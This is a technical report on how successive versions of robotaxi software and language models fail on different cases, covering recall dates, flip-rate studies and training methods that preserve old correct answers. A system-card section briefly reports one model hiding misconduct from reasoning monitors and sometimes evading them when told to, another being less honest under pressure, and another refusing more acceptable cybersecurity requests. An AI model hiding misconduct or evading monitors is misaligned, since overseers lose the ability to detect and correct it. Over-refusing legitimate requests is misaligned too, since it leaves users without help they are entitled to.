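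Self-driving cars had struggled with hand signals before. Austin has recorded problems with self-driving cars from all companies since 2023, and The Texas Tribune notes that the 230 entries include cars that ignored police officers' directions. Waymo may have fixed the case of the hidden officer but not the others.

### What the production dates reveal

Each recall report has a field for production dates. For a faulty brake hose, these would be the dates when a factory made it. For driving software, they show which period of the software's history the manufacturer considers defective, which helps separate new errors from old ones.

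| Recall | Error | Production dates | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | Driving on past a stopped school bus | August 20 to November 5, 2025 | 11 weeks |
| 26E026 | Driving into deep water on faster roads | March 17, 2022 to April 20, 2026 | 4 years, 1 month |
| 26E035 | Entering freeway construction zones | March 17, 2022 to May 19, 2026 | 4 years, 2 months |

The school bus recall covers the period from one software release to the release that contained the hotfix. Such a short period is typical of a regression, because the manufacturer can name the version that introduced the fault. The other two recalls go back more than four years, with no such version identified. Waymo presumably released many updates in that time, but apparently none made the cars reliable in deep water or around freeway construction.

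The long periods may not show when the errors began. Two unrelated errors are unlikely to have begun on the same day, so March 17, 2022 is probably when Waymo's records of the affected systems start. Waymo may not have tested whether its 2022 software would have driven into the same construction zones. It also opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so older versions had fewer chances to make the mistake. A 2024 release might have introduced the fault without anyone noticing.

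The end dates also differ in meaning. In the school bus recall, the end date is the date of the corrected software, while in the flood and construction recalls it is the day Waymo restricted where its cars could drive. The software update for construction zones came four weeks after the end date, and the one for floods had not arrived when Waymo filed.

Someone who maintains an error catalogue can use the dates as a first guide. If an error has a short period, it belongs to certain releases, and the maintainer can mark its entry as probably out of date once the fleet is running later ones. An error with a long period has persisted through many updates and should stay in the catalogue until there is good evidence that it is gone. The school bus recall shows the limit of this rule. Its 11-week period applies to one cause of the error, and cars were still passing buses the following March.

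### What recall reports leave out

Recall reports contain no error rates. Waymo's reports estimate that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect, which means only that every car runs the software, not that every car fails at every school bus. Calculating a rate requires knowing how often the cars met a stopped bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for this number and for the exact software version at the time of each incident. The recall report that Waymo filed a week later contains neither.

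The available figures allow only a rough estimate of how often Waymo's cars were cited. At two million miles a week, the cars drove about 18 million miles in the nine weeks between the broad deployment and the completed hotfix. They received twelve citations in that period, or one per 1.5 million miles. But they probably drove most of those miles with no stopped school bus in sight, so the rate per bus must have been far higher.

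The number of citations also depends on how closely school buses are monitored. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, and they record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by drivers of all kinds. In a district without cameras, the same software could make the same mistake every week without anyone issuing a citation.

Recall reports also leave out an update's improvements. Waymo changed its prediction method for a reason, and the August release may have prevented other errors, perhaps more than it caused. In the earlier example's terms, a recall report describes some of the negative flips and none of the positive ones, so it can't show whether an update made the cars safer overall. Fleet-wide crash statistics are better suited to that question.

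Finally, an error gets a recall report only if somebody notices it and the company or the regulator judges it to be a safety risk. Before deciding on the school bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally. By then the hotfix had been on every affected car for two weeks. In Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email of November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office had also asked Waymo whether it planned to file a recall for the fix. Without the video from Atlanta and the cameras in Austin, the company might have judged the matter differently. A regression that engineers find and correct in the next scheduled release, before anyone outside complains, may leave no public record.

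## How much do successive language model versions differ, case by case?

Language models are easier to compare than robotaxis, because anyone with access to two versions can give both the same questions. Researchers have done this mostly with small open models, whose weights anyone can download. On a hard multiple-choice test, an update to such a model changes the result for roughly 20% to 30% of the questions, and the model can lose nearly as many correct answers as it gains. For the strongest models, the public evidence is mainly developers' scores for whole categories of tasks, and some of those scores also get worse when a new model comes out.

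### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known comparison is *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same tasks. In the paper's first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while that of GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The test used 500 different numbers, though Fortune (2023) described the figures as repeated answers about a single number, 17077. All 500 were prime, so the right answer was always yes.

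Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, also tested 500 composite numbers (numbers that are not prime). The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that the number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. On a test that contains only primes, the March version would therefore score nearly 100% and the June version nearly zero. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were mostly guessing. The March version would list the possible factors and answer that none divided the number, without doing the divisions.

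They argued more broadly that a model's capabilities differ from its behaviour. A language model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat for a routine update. Developers regularly carry out the cheaper later stages, called post-training, which shape how the model answers. An update can therefore change a model's behaviour drastically while leaving its capabilities mostly unchanged.

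Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in the revised paper. On the expanded test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's June score of 51.1% fits the objection, since a model that calls every number composite gets half of a balanced test right.

The choice of composite numbers probably explains the March figure of 84%, which is harder to reconcile with guessing. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to reach 84% overall. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are even or end in 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. The March version could probably identify a composite from its last digit, but rarely found a less obvious factor.

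### What survives the objection

Other findings in the revised paper do not depend on whether GPT-4 could test for primes. Although the prompts told the models to think step by step, GPT-4's answers to the prime question fell from an average of 638 characters in March to four in June, about the length of a bare "[No]". Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same change when they repeated the test.

On another task, the missing steps clearly mattered. Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy numbers" there were in a short range. (A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits, again and again, eventually gives 1.)

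| GPT-4's accuracy on happy numbers | Without the step-by-step instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| March version | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June version | 32.0% | 35.2% |

The March version must have done much of the arithmetic, because the right answer could be anything from 0 to 4 and guessing couldn't have scored 83.6%. The June version may still have been able to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in an October talk that users needed only slightly different prompts to get the old capability back. But anyone who kept the March prompt would have seen the share of correct answers fall by more than half.

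In a test of 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed without editing fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version put formatting marks around the code, which stopped the programs from running. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March ones, so the update had improved GPT-4's programming even though it no longer returned code in a form that would run.

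Formatting could also raise the new version's score. In a question-answering tool that required replies in a fixed format, GPT-4's share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in the March version to 37.8% in the new one. The March version had sometimes found the right answer but given it in a form the tool couldn't read.

The medical exam results are closer to those of an ordinary update. GPT-4's accuracy on US licensing questions fell 4.5 points, from 86.6% to 82.1%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Negative flips must therefore have made up between 4.5% and about 8.4% of all questions, with positive flips offsetting any beyond 4.5%.

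Chance explains only some of these changes. The June version of GPT-3.5 answered 27% of the questions in an opinion survey differently from the March version. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post, quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that GPT-4 had improved on most measures but might do worse on some tasks. Whether the cause is lost ability or changed behaviour matters little for an error catalogue, because a tool that can't parse the model's answer fails either way. If only the behaviour has changed, though, a new prompt may be an easier fix.

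### Ten answers to every question

A single answer from each version can't show whether a change would happen again, so Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each version every question ten times. The 2,000 questions, each with ten possible answers, came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and were split equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli compared two pairs of small open models, Meta's Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, and collected 80,000 answers.

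To separate real changes from chance, Cacioli borrowed the reliable change index from clinical psychology. Psychologists use it to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the usual measurement error. For a test question, the calculation is:

- reliable change index = (new share correct − old share correct) / standard error of the difference

The standard error is an estimate of how much the difference would vary by chance. Cacioli calculated it from how well the two halves of a model's ten answers agreed, and got 0.085 for the Llama pair and 0.055 for the Qwen pair. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. If Llama 3 answers a question correctly four times out of ten and Llama 3.1 seven times, the index is 0.3 / 0.085 = 3.5, a reliable improvement. For both pairs, the smallest change that could count as reliable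 was two answers out of ten.

| | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 37.0% → 38.6% | 44.9% → 47.7% |
| Questions reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| No reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |
| Subject with more losses than gains | Physics | Law |

By these figures, Llama's 1.6-point gain came from about 220 questions that got better and 206 that got worse. Among the reliably changed questions, the median change in correct answers out of ten was five for Llama and nine for Qwen. Qwen thus typically went from almost always right to almost always wrong on such a question, or the reverse.

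The losses varied by subject. In physics, Llama 3.1 improved on only 66 questions for every 100 it got worse on. In law, Qwen 3 improved on 80 for every 100 it got worse on. Both had more gains than losses in the other three subjects. Someone who switched to Llama 3.1 for its higher overall score but used it mainly for physics would probably have gotten more wrong answers.

New failures also appeared on questions that the old version had usually answered correctly. Cacioli found that, of 187 questions Llama 3 had answered correctly at least eight times out of ten, the new version did reliably worse on 105. The share would be lower across all questions, because the analysis excluded those that both versions always got right. Still, a list of Llama 3's usual mistakes would have included few of those 105.

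Cacioli also scored the Llama versions in the usual way, with one answer per question and no randomness. This single-shot scoring missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%). If a model goes from answering a question correctly every time to six times out of ten, its most probable answer may well still be right. Of the 329 changes that single-shot scoring flagged, 83 (25%) were not reliable by Cacioli's measure.

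### Problems with the counts

The Llama counts in Cacioli's paper are inconsistent. The shares in the table above add up to 426 changed questions in the whole test. Elsewhere, the paper excludes the questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, and reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations among the rest. That makes 591 changes in only part of the test, more than the 426 in all of it. If 591 is correct, the Llama update changed about 30% of the questions rather than 21%, which would put it slightly above the Qwen update's 28%.

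Qwen's deteriorations also failed a check against chance. Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and counted the apparent improvements and deteriorations that resulted. For Qwen, the count stayed below 299 in 95% of the shuffles. Its 306 actual improvements just exceeded that threshold, but its 254 deteriorations did not.

This sounds worse than it probably is. The benchmark figures match what randomly reversing the direction of each change would produce. With 560 changed questions, this would give about 280 changes in each direction and, 95% of the time, no more than about 299 in a given direction. If the benchmarks were calculated this way, the check tests whether one direction outnumbers the other by more than chance would allow, but reveals little about whether the individual changes are real. By the same reasoning, the Llama benchmark of 229 fits a total of 426 changes, but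 Cacioli compared it with counts that add up to 591. With the smaller total, neither Llama's 220 improvements nor its 206 deteriorations would exceed the benchmark.

More seriously, the threshold of two answers out of ten is too low for some questions. If both versions have a 50% chance of getting a question right, their scores out of ten will differ by two or more about half the time. Cacioli used one average standard error for all questions in a pair, and that average is small because more than half the questions had no variation. Some of the smaller "reliable" changes are therefore probably noise, though the large ones, such as a shift of nine answers out of ten, are not.

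Cacioli tested only two pairs of models, on one test. Each model had seven or eight billion weights and was run in compressed form. The models are also much weaker than those most people use now. The finding that gains and losses can nearly cancel out is convincing for these models, but the exact percentages should not be applied to others.

### Flip rates in other small models

Two other comparisons cover more updates, using one answer per question. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's Llama, Microsoft's Phi, and Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama. They gave the old and new versions the same extra training for each task, then counted negative flips. The last column below converts their rates to a share of the questions the old version answered correctly. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a text, and GSM8K consists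 of school maths problems.

| Test | Update | Score | Negative flip rate, all cases | Negative flip rate, old successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Vicuna 1.3 → 1.5 | 72.2% → 71.5% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| HellaSwag | Llama 1 → 2 | 72.7% → 72.9% | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| HellaSwag | Phi 1.5 → 2 | 69.8% → 78.0% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| HellaSwag | Phi 1 → 1.5 | 32.4% → 69.8% | 2.5% | 7.6% |
| GSM8K | Vicuna 1.3 → 1.5 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 11.6% | 43% |
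| GSM8K | Llama 1 → 2 | 24.5% → 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| GSM8K | Phi 1.5 → 2 | 30.0% → 48.2% | 5.9% | 20% |
| GSM8K | Phi 1 → 1.5 | 3.4% → 30.0% | 2.0% | 59% |

Echterhoff and colleagues point out that smaller overall gains came with more negative flips, and the all-cases column follows this pattern exactly in both tests. An update that barely changes the score may therefore need more checking than one that improves it a lot. Llama 2 scored only 0.2 points higher than Llama 1 on HellaSwag, but about 21% of the results changed.

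The pattern arises partly because a model cannot lose more correct answers than its predecessor had. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the maths problems, so its successor's negative flip rate could not exceed 3.4% of all cases. The successor still failed 59% of the problems Phi 1 had solved, the worst result in the last column. The pattern is therefore a reason to be suspicious of small updates, but it does not show that large ones are safe.

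Summaries had even higher flip rates, up to 55% in the paper's table for dialogue summaries. A flip here means only that the new summary shares fewer words with a human-written one than the old summary did. Slightly different wording can cause a flip, so these rates are poor estimates of how often users would notice a mistake.

Sheng and Lu tested five updates from 2024 and 2025, involving some of the same models that Cacioli tested. Their rates are shares of the tasks the old version got right. The figures in brackets are changes in the overall score, in percentage points. MATH contains harder maths problems than GSM8K, and MBPP contains short programming tasks.

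| Update | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | 29.3% (+2.1) | 2.6% (+3.1) | 5.2% (+7.5) | 13.5% (+2.8) |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 29.1% (−0.6) | 8.1% (+4.8) | 20.0% (+23.6) | 10.1% (+2.2) |
| Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | 28.3% (+1.8) | 23.6% (+12.7) | 55.2% (+1.8) | 14.0% (+9.4) |
| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | 27.4% (+8.2) | 4.2% (+9.2) | 6.1% (+19.6) | 11.7% (+8.5) |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | 24.7% (+14.2) | 4.9% (+35.6) | 17.7% (+32.0) | 12.9% (+15.0) |

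The same update could lose far more successes on one kind of task than on another. Moving from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 lost one in 38 of the earlier successes on school maths, but almost one in three on MMLU-Pro. Many of the earlier MMLU-Pro successes were probably lucky guesses, which an update is likely to turn into errors, since these models got only 28% to 42% right before the update and had to answer without working through the question.

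Small gains are only weakly linked to many flips in these results. The link roughly holds on MMLU-Pro but not on GSM8K, where the new Mistral gained 12.7 points but failed 23.6% of the problems the old version had solved. The old version's ability seems to matter more on GSM8K, where Qwen 2.5 already solved 91% of the problems and the old Mistral solved 42%.

In one of Sheng and Lu's examples, Qwen 3 made an elementary mistake that Qwen 2.5 did not, although Qwen 3 scored higher on the test. Judy teaches five classes on each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class who each pay $15. Qwen 2.5 correctly calculated her weekly income as $7,425. Qwen 3 answered $2,925, which is the income from 13 classes instead of 33, as if Judy taught only five classes in total from Monday to Friday.

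### Where the strongest models got worse

The developers of the strongest models test each new one against its predecessor and publish the results in a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two forms of one model with different safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days later, on September 3. The Anthropic and OpenAI models both outperformed their predecessors on most measures of ability but were worse in some respects. Other system cards from 2026 show similarly mixed results.

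| New model | Compared with | Worse | Better | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Recent Claude models | Somewhat more undesirable answers to single harmful requests; less honest under pressure | Fewer false claims to have completed a task | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Earlier Claude models | Some answers to users who discuss suicide or self-harm | No specific gain in this area | Anthropic |
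| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Longer and more detailed answers than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm | Fewer failed answers about elections | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | More refusals of acceptable requests in cybersecurity coding tests | Much more reliable refusal of malicious ones | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Written reasoning less likely to reveal misconduct | Resistance to hidden malicious instructions up from 96.23% to 99.79% | OpenAI |

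Sonnet 5's results illustrate a trade-off in which a more cautious model refuses more malicious requests but may also refuse a security engineer's legitimate one. A safeguard built for Sonnet 4.6 might focus on catching harmful code, while users of Sonnet 5 would also need a way to appeal mistaken refusals.

By contrast, on factual questions that it had to answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, according to Anthropic. Its net score was slightly lower, by less than the margin of error.

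To see how this can happen, take some invented numbers and suppose the net score is correct answers minus incorrect ones:

| Out of 100 questions | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| New model | 60 | 31 | 9 | 29 |

The net scores are almost the same, but the new model invents facts over 50% more often. A researcher who checks every answer may prefer the new model, but a hospital that lets staff rely on any answer the model gives should prefer the old one.

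A change in the harness can hide a regression from some users. Anthropic largely dealt with the problems in Fable 5's answers about suicide and self-harm by updating the standing instructions on claude.ai, its chat service, while it worked on a fix in training. Another company that uses the same model with different instructions may still encounter the problems.

GPT-6 Astra's main regression is that its mistakes are harder for people to detect. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra behaved better overall, with about half as many flags for serious misconduct in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But the two findings are hard to separate, because a model that hides its misconduct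 better may also receive fewer flags.

Astra's score for handling hateful requests that included images was also lower than its predecessor's, though the difference was not statistically significant. By contrast, OpenAI reports a clear gain in operating a computer, from 65.7% to 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 test. None of these scores shows how many individual cases got better or worse.

The choice of test cases also favours the new model. OpenAI built its main safety test around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. Because the test consists largely of the old model's failures, it can show many positive flips but few negative ones, which makes it useful for checking whether old problems are gone but poorly suited to finding new ones.

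Comparisons across several years of system cards are even less reliable. OpenAI warns that its test cases, policies and grading methods change, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable. Even within one card, an older model's scores may come from a later version than the one first released. OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a health test in September, nearly three weeks after publication, because the test had been set up wrongly.

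### How many mistakes carry over?

The published flip counts are also enough to calculate backward error compatibility, the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. An old error catalogue would cover that share.

The next table gives this share for several updates, calculated from the results of Sheng and Lu and of Echterhoff and colleagues. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the share would equal the old version's error rate, shown in the last column. PIQA tests whether a model can tell which of two solutions to an everyday physical problem is sensible.

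| Update | Test | New version's errors that the old version also made | Share expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | 87% | 68% |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | MMLU-Pro | 87% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | MMLU-Pro | 78% | 59% |
| Llama 1 → 2 | HellaSwag | 62% | 27% |
| Llama 1 → 2 | PIQA | 54% | 25% |
| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | GSM8K | 63% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | GSM8K | 62% | 9% |

In every case, the versions share more errors than unrelated models would. The high figures for MMLU-Pro are the least informative, because the old versions failed most of that test, so almost any new error was likely to fall on a question they had also got wrong. The maths results are more informative because Qwen 2.5 failed only 9% of the problems, yet those problems account for 62% of Qwen 3's errors. Testers looking for Qwen 3's errors could usefully have started with the problems Qwen 2.5 failed.

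Qwen 2 got about 244 of the 1,319 maths problems wrong. Qwen 2.5 got about 123 wrong, including 45 that Qwen 2 had solved, and Qwen 3 got about 82 wrong, including 31 that Qwen 2.5 had solved. The total fell by two-thirds over the two updates, but more than a third of each new version's errors were on problems that the previous version had solved.

Two versions can also give different wrong answers to the same question. This can't happen on PIQA, where each question has only one wrong answer, but it can on maths problems, which have any number of them. Echterhoff and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, which counts every case where the new version is wrong and its answer differs from the old version's. It includes ordinary negative flips as well as cases where one wrong answer has replaced another. If the old version reported a missing dose as zero and the new one invents a plausible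 number, both answers are wrong, but a check for zeros no longer catches the error.

A catalogue's owner also can't predict the changes by watching another company's model. Cacioli compared the Llama and Qwen updates on the 431 questions that could be analysed for both and found a correlation of only 0.11 between their changes. Knowing that a question became harder for Llama barely helps predict whether it became harder for Qwen.

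## Why does a new version fail in new places, and can training prevent it?

New versions fail in new places mainly because training controls how many mistakes a model makes much more tightly than which mistakes it makes. Training for one skill can also weaken another, and software built around the old model's outputs can fail when those outputs change. Developers can train a new version to keep its predecessor's correct answers. In published experiments, this has removed up to about three-quarters of negative flips (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong), but it usually reduced accuracy, required more computing power or gave up some of the new version's improvements.

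### Same score, different mistakes

A typical update changes several things at once, such as the training data and the size of the model. But a new version makes different errors even if the only change is the seed, a number that engineers tend to pick arbitrarily. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and the seed determines both.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. Each labelled about 75.9% of the test photos correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but two of these classifiers gave different labels to 16% of the photos on average. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training process underspecified because it can produce many models that do equally well on test data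 resembling the training data, and nothing in the process selects between them.

Some of those disagreements are photos that both models get wrong in different ways, so the share of negative flips is lower. Yan and colleagues counted the flips directly for ResNet-18, a small image classifier. They trained it twice on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, and got error rates of 30.2% and 30.3%. Negative flips made up 6.4% of all cases. A list of the first model's errors would therefore have missed 21% of the second model's, although the two had the same design, the same training data and nearly the same error rate.

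The same happens with text. Xie and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on seven language tasks, then repeated the training with different random seeds. Average accuracy barely moved, from 84.6% to 84.1%, but 4.3% of all cases were negative flips. The rate was highest, at 11.4%, on the task with the fewest training examples (about 2,500), perhaps because less data leaves more possible solutions.

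These flips can also cluster. Xie and colleagues wrote sets of test sentences that each checked one skill, such as recognising that a sentence keeps its meaning when a synonym replaces an adjective. The old model passed every synonym case, but the new one, a larger version of BERT, failed 42% of them with one seed and 77% on average across five seeds. Models tended to pass or fail nearly all the cases in a set, and the seed influenced which sets they failed. A model's overall score might therefore hardly change even when an update makes it fail on one whole kind of sentence.

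The differences grow on unfamiliar inputs. When D'Amour and colleagues gave their 50 classifiers photos of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the average disagreement rose from 16% to 51%. On heavily pixelated photos, the standard deviation of the models' accuracy was 2.4 points, more than 20 times that on the ordinary test. The researchers also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random start of the last training stage. The models' scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. A clinic with a new camera could therefore get better or worse results from a retrained model even if its score on the standard test had stayed the same.

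Stronger models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the photo experiment with a much larger classifier, starting all 30 copies from the same pretrained weights. Two copies disagreed on 6.4% of the ordinary photos and 25% of the unusual ones. Disagreement fell partly because more accurate models have fewer errors to disagree about.

### Gains in one skill, losses in another

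A model's skills share the same weights, so training that improves one can damage another, an effect researchers call forgetting. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures forgetting when Mistral 7B, a small open language model, is trained to give answers that people prefer. It tests two common training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has the model write its own answers, then adjusts the model according to scores from a second model, called a reward model.

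| Test | Before | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 39.9% | 34.6% | 5.5% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 61.0% | 59.9% | 55.5% |
| Resisting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 47.0% | 51.5% | 63.9% |
| Sensible continuations (HellaSwag) | 62.5% | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Average of all six tests | 60.5% | 60.7% | 58.6% |

DPO wiped out most of the model's success in maths, while the average fell by less than two points.

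The formula that DPO optimises helps explain how a model can get worse at giving good answers. For each pair, training tries to increase this gap:

- gap = log(new probability of the better answer / old probability) − log(new probability of the worse answer / old probability)

Suppose both answers start with a probability of 10%. If the better one falls to 5% and the worse one to 1%, the gap has grown, so the training objective has improved even though the model is now half as likely to write the better answer. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that avoided the collapse in maths by keeping the better answers likely.

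As with GPT-4 and the prime numbers, the score alone doesn't show whether Mistral lost the ability to calculate or only changed how it presents its answers.

Researchers still disagree about whether developers can predict how much a model will forget. Sheng and Lu cite two 2025 studies on whether forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning shifts the model's output probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of this shift strongly and consistently predicts forgetting, while Howard Chen and colleagues found its predictive value limited and inconsistent. Both teams measured average losses in controlled fine-tuning, so their results don't show which individual answers a real update will break.

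Skills can also interfere with each other when a model learns them together. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained an image classifier on half of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, then trained a new one from scratch on all of them. The error rate on the original categories rose from 25.6% to 28.4%. The new classifier had more categories to tell apart, and it couldn't have forgotten anything because it never had the old one's weights. In a smaller experiment, learning to recognise dogs interfered with recognising cats, which look similar.

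### Software built around the old outputs

Companies rarely use a classifier alone. Yan and colleagues describe systems that search or group images by the classifier's output, or use it for further reasoning, and they warn that changing the classifier can break the whole system. In 2020, they gave this as the reason companies seldom updated such models despite steady progress in research. Developers now replace language models every few months.

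Waymo's school bus fault was a failure of this kind. A new model can cause such a failure without making a new mistake of its own if its confidence levels change. Two of the eye disease models that D'Amour and colleagues trained gave equally realistic probabilities for images from familiar cameras, but clearly different probabilities for images from the unfamiliar camera. If a clinic refers every patient whose estimated probability of disease is above 70%, switching between these two models could change who gets referred, even though the models differ only in their random seed.

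Language models have a similar dependence. Many companies take a general model and add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they train for one task. Echterhoff and colleagues note that every adapter needs retraining when the general model underneath it changes. One update by the model's developer can therefore lead to dozens of updates by its customers, each with its own negative flips. According to Sheng and Lu, Echterhoff and colleagues' method trains a compatibility adapter between versions.

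The training methods below compare the new model's answers with the old model's or with the correct ones. They don't run the surrounding software, so they can't detect a failure that occurs only when the new model and that software work together.

### Extra weight on what the old version got right

During training, a computer adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how bad the model's answers are. Yan and colleagues add a second term to the loss for departing from the old version. They call the approach positive-congruent training:

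- total loss = ordinary loss + λ × congruence loss
- congruence loss = sum over all training examples of (α + β × *r*) × distance between the old and new outputs

Here *r* is 1 if the old version got the example right and 0 if it got it wrong. λ sets the weight of the second term, α is the base weight for every example, and β is the extra weight for examples the old version got right. With α = 1 and β = 5, the second term penalizes a departure from the old output six times as heavily when the old version was right as when it was wrong.

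The next table shows the effect of different weights when they trained ResNet-18 a second time on the same photos.

| α | β | Negative flip rate, all cases | New version's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.44% | 30.29% |
| 0 | 1 | 5.25% | 31.52% |
| 1 | 0 | 3.90% | 31.12% |
| 1 | 5 | 2.35% | 30.47% |
| 1 | 20 | 6.94% | 33.55% |

The best setting removed nearly two-thirds of the negative flips and raised the error rate by only 0.2 points. Too much extra weight made both figures worse. Surprisingly, imitating the old version on examples it got wrong also helped. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples before it can reproduce the successes.

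Retraining the same model is an easy case, because the new version has no improvement to lose. When Yan and colleagues moved from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, the method cut the negative flip rate from 4.9% to 2.9% and raised the new version's error rate from 25.9% to 26.3%. When they used both a larger model and more training data, the method cut the negative flip rate from 3.6% to 2.3% but raised the error rate from 23.8% to 28.6%. Positive flips, calculated from these figures, fell from about 15.1% of all cases to 9.5%, a much larger drop than the one in negative flips.

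### Averaging several models

If a seed gives each model its own quirks, averaging several models should cancel many of them. Yan and colleagues replaced the old and new ResNet-18 models each with an ensemble of 16 separately trained copies, whose outputs they averaged. The negative flip rate fell from 6.4% to 1.7%, and the new version's error rate fell from 30.3% to 26.0%. The new ensemble had no information about the old one beyond the shared training data.

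All 16 copies have to process every photo, which takes a lot of computing power. Yan and colleagues consider this impractical for large services and treat the result mainly as a target for methods that need less computation.

On seven language tasks, Xie and colleagues compared a vote among five models with distillation, which trains a single new model to imitate the old one's outputs. The percentages are averages over the seven tasks.

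| Update | Untreated | Distillation | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, new seed: negative flips | 4.3% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| BERT, new seed: accuracy | 84.1% | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| BERT to larger BERT: negative flips | 4.6% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| BERT to larger BERT: accuracy | 86.1% | 87.3% | 86.7% |

Voting worked better when only the seed had changed, while distillation worked better when the model itself had changed. This may be because voting removes the random quirks of individual models but leaves any difference that the larger models share. The tests of single language skills are consistent with this. On average, larger models newly failed 38% of these cases when neither method was used, compared with 33% for voting and 20% for distillation.

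Xie and colleagues also found a way to avoid running five models at once. They trained 20 and kept the one with the lowest average negative flip rate against the other 19. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, this lowered the rate from 4.3% to 2.8% for updates to a new seed and from 5.4% to 4.2% for updates to the larger model. Training 20 copies is affordable for BERT, but hardly for a language model that costs many millions of dollars to train once.

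### A compatibility adapter

MUSCLE, the method of Echterhoff and colleagues, leaves the general language model alone and changes only the adapter. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Train an adapter for the task on the old model, and another on the new model.
2. Make a copy of the new adapter and continue training it on the same task.
3. Wherever the copy predicts the next piece of text correctly, pull its probabilities towards those of the new model.
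4. Wherever it predicts wrongly, pull them towards those of the old model.

The finished adapter runs on the new model alone, so the company doesn't have to keep the old one in service.

| Update | Test | Negative flip rate, all cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 → 2 | HellaSwag | 10.3% → 6.1% | 72.9% → 79.5% |
| Llama 1 → 2 | GSM8K | 8.5% → 7.6% | 33.1% → 36.7% |
| Phi 1.5 → 2 | HellaSwag | 3.1% → 3.3% | 78.0% → 77.9% |
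| Phi 1.5 → 2 | GSM8K | 5.9% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 50.7% |
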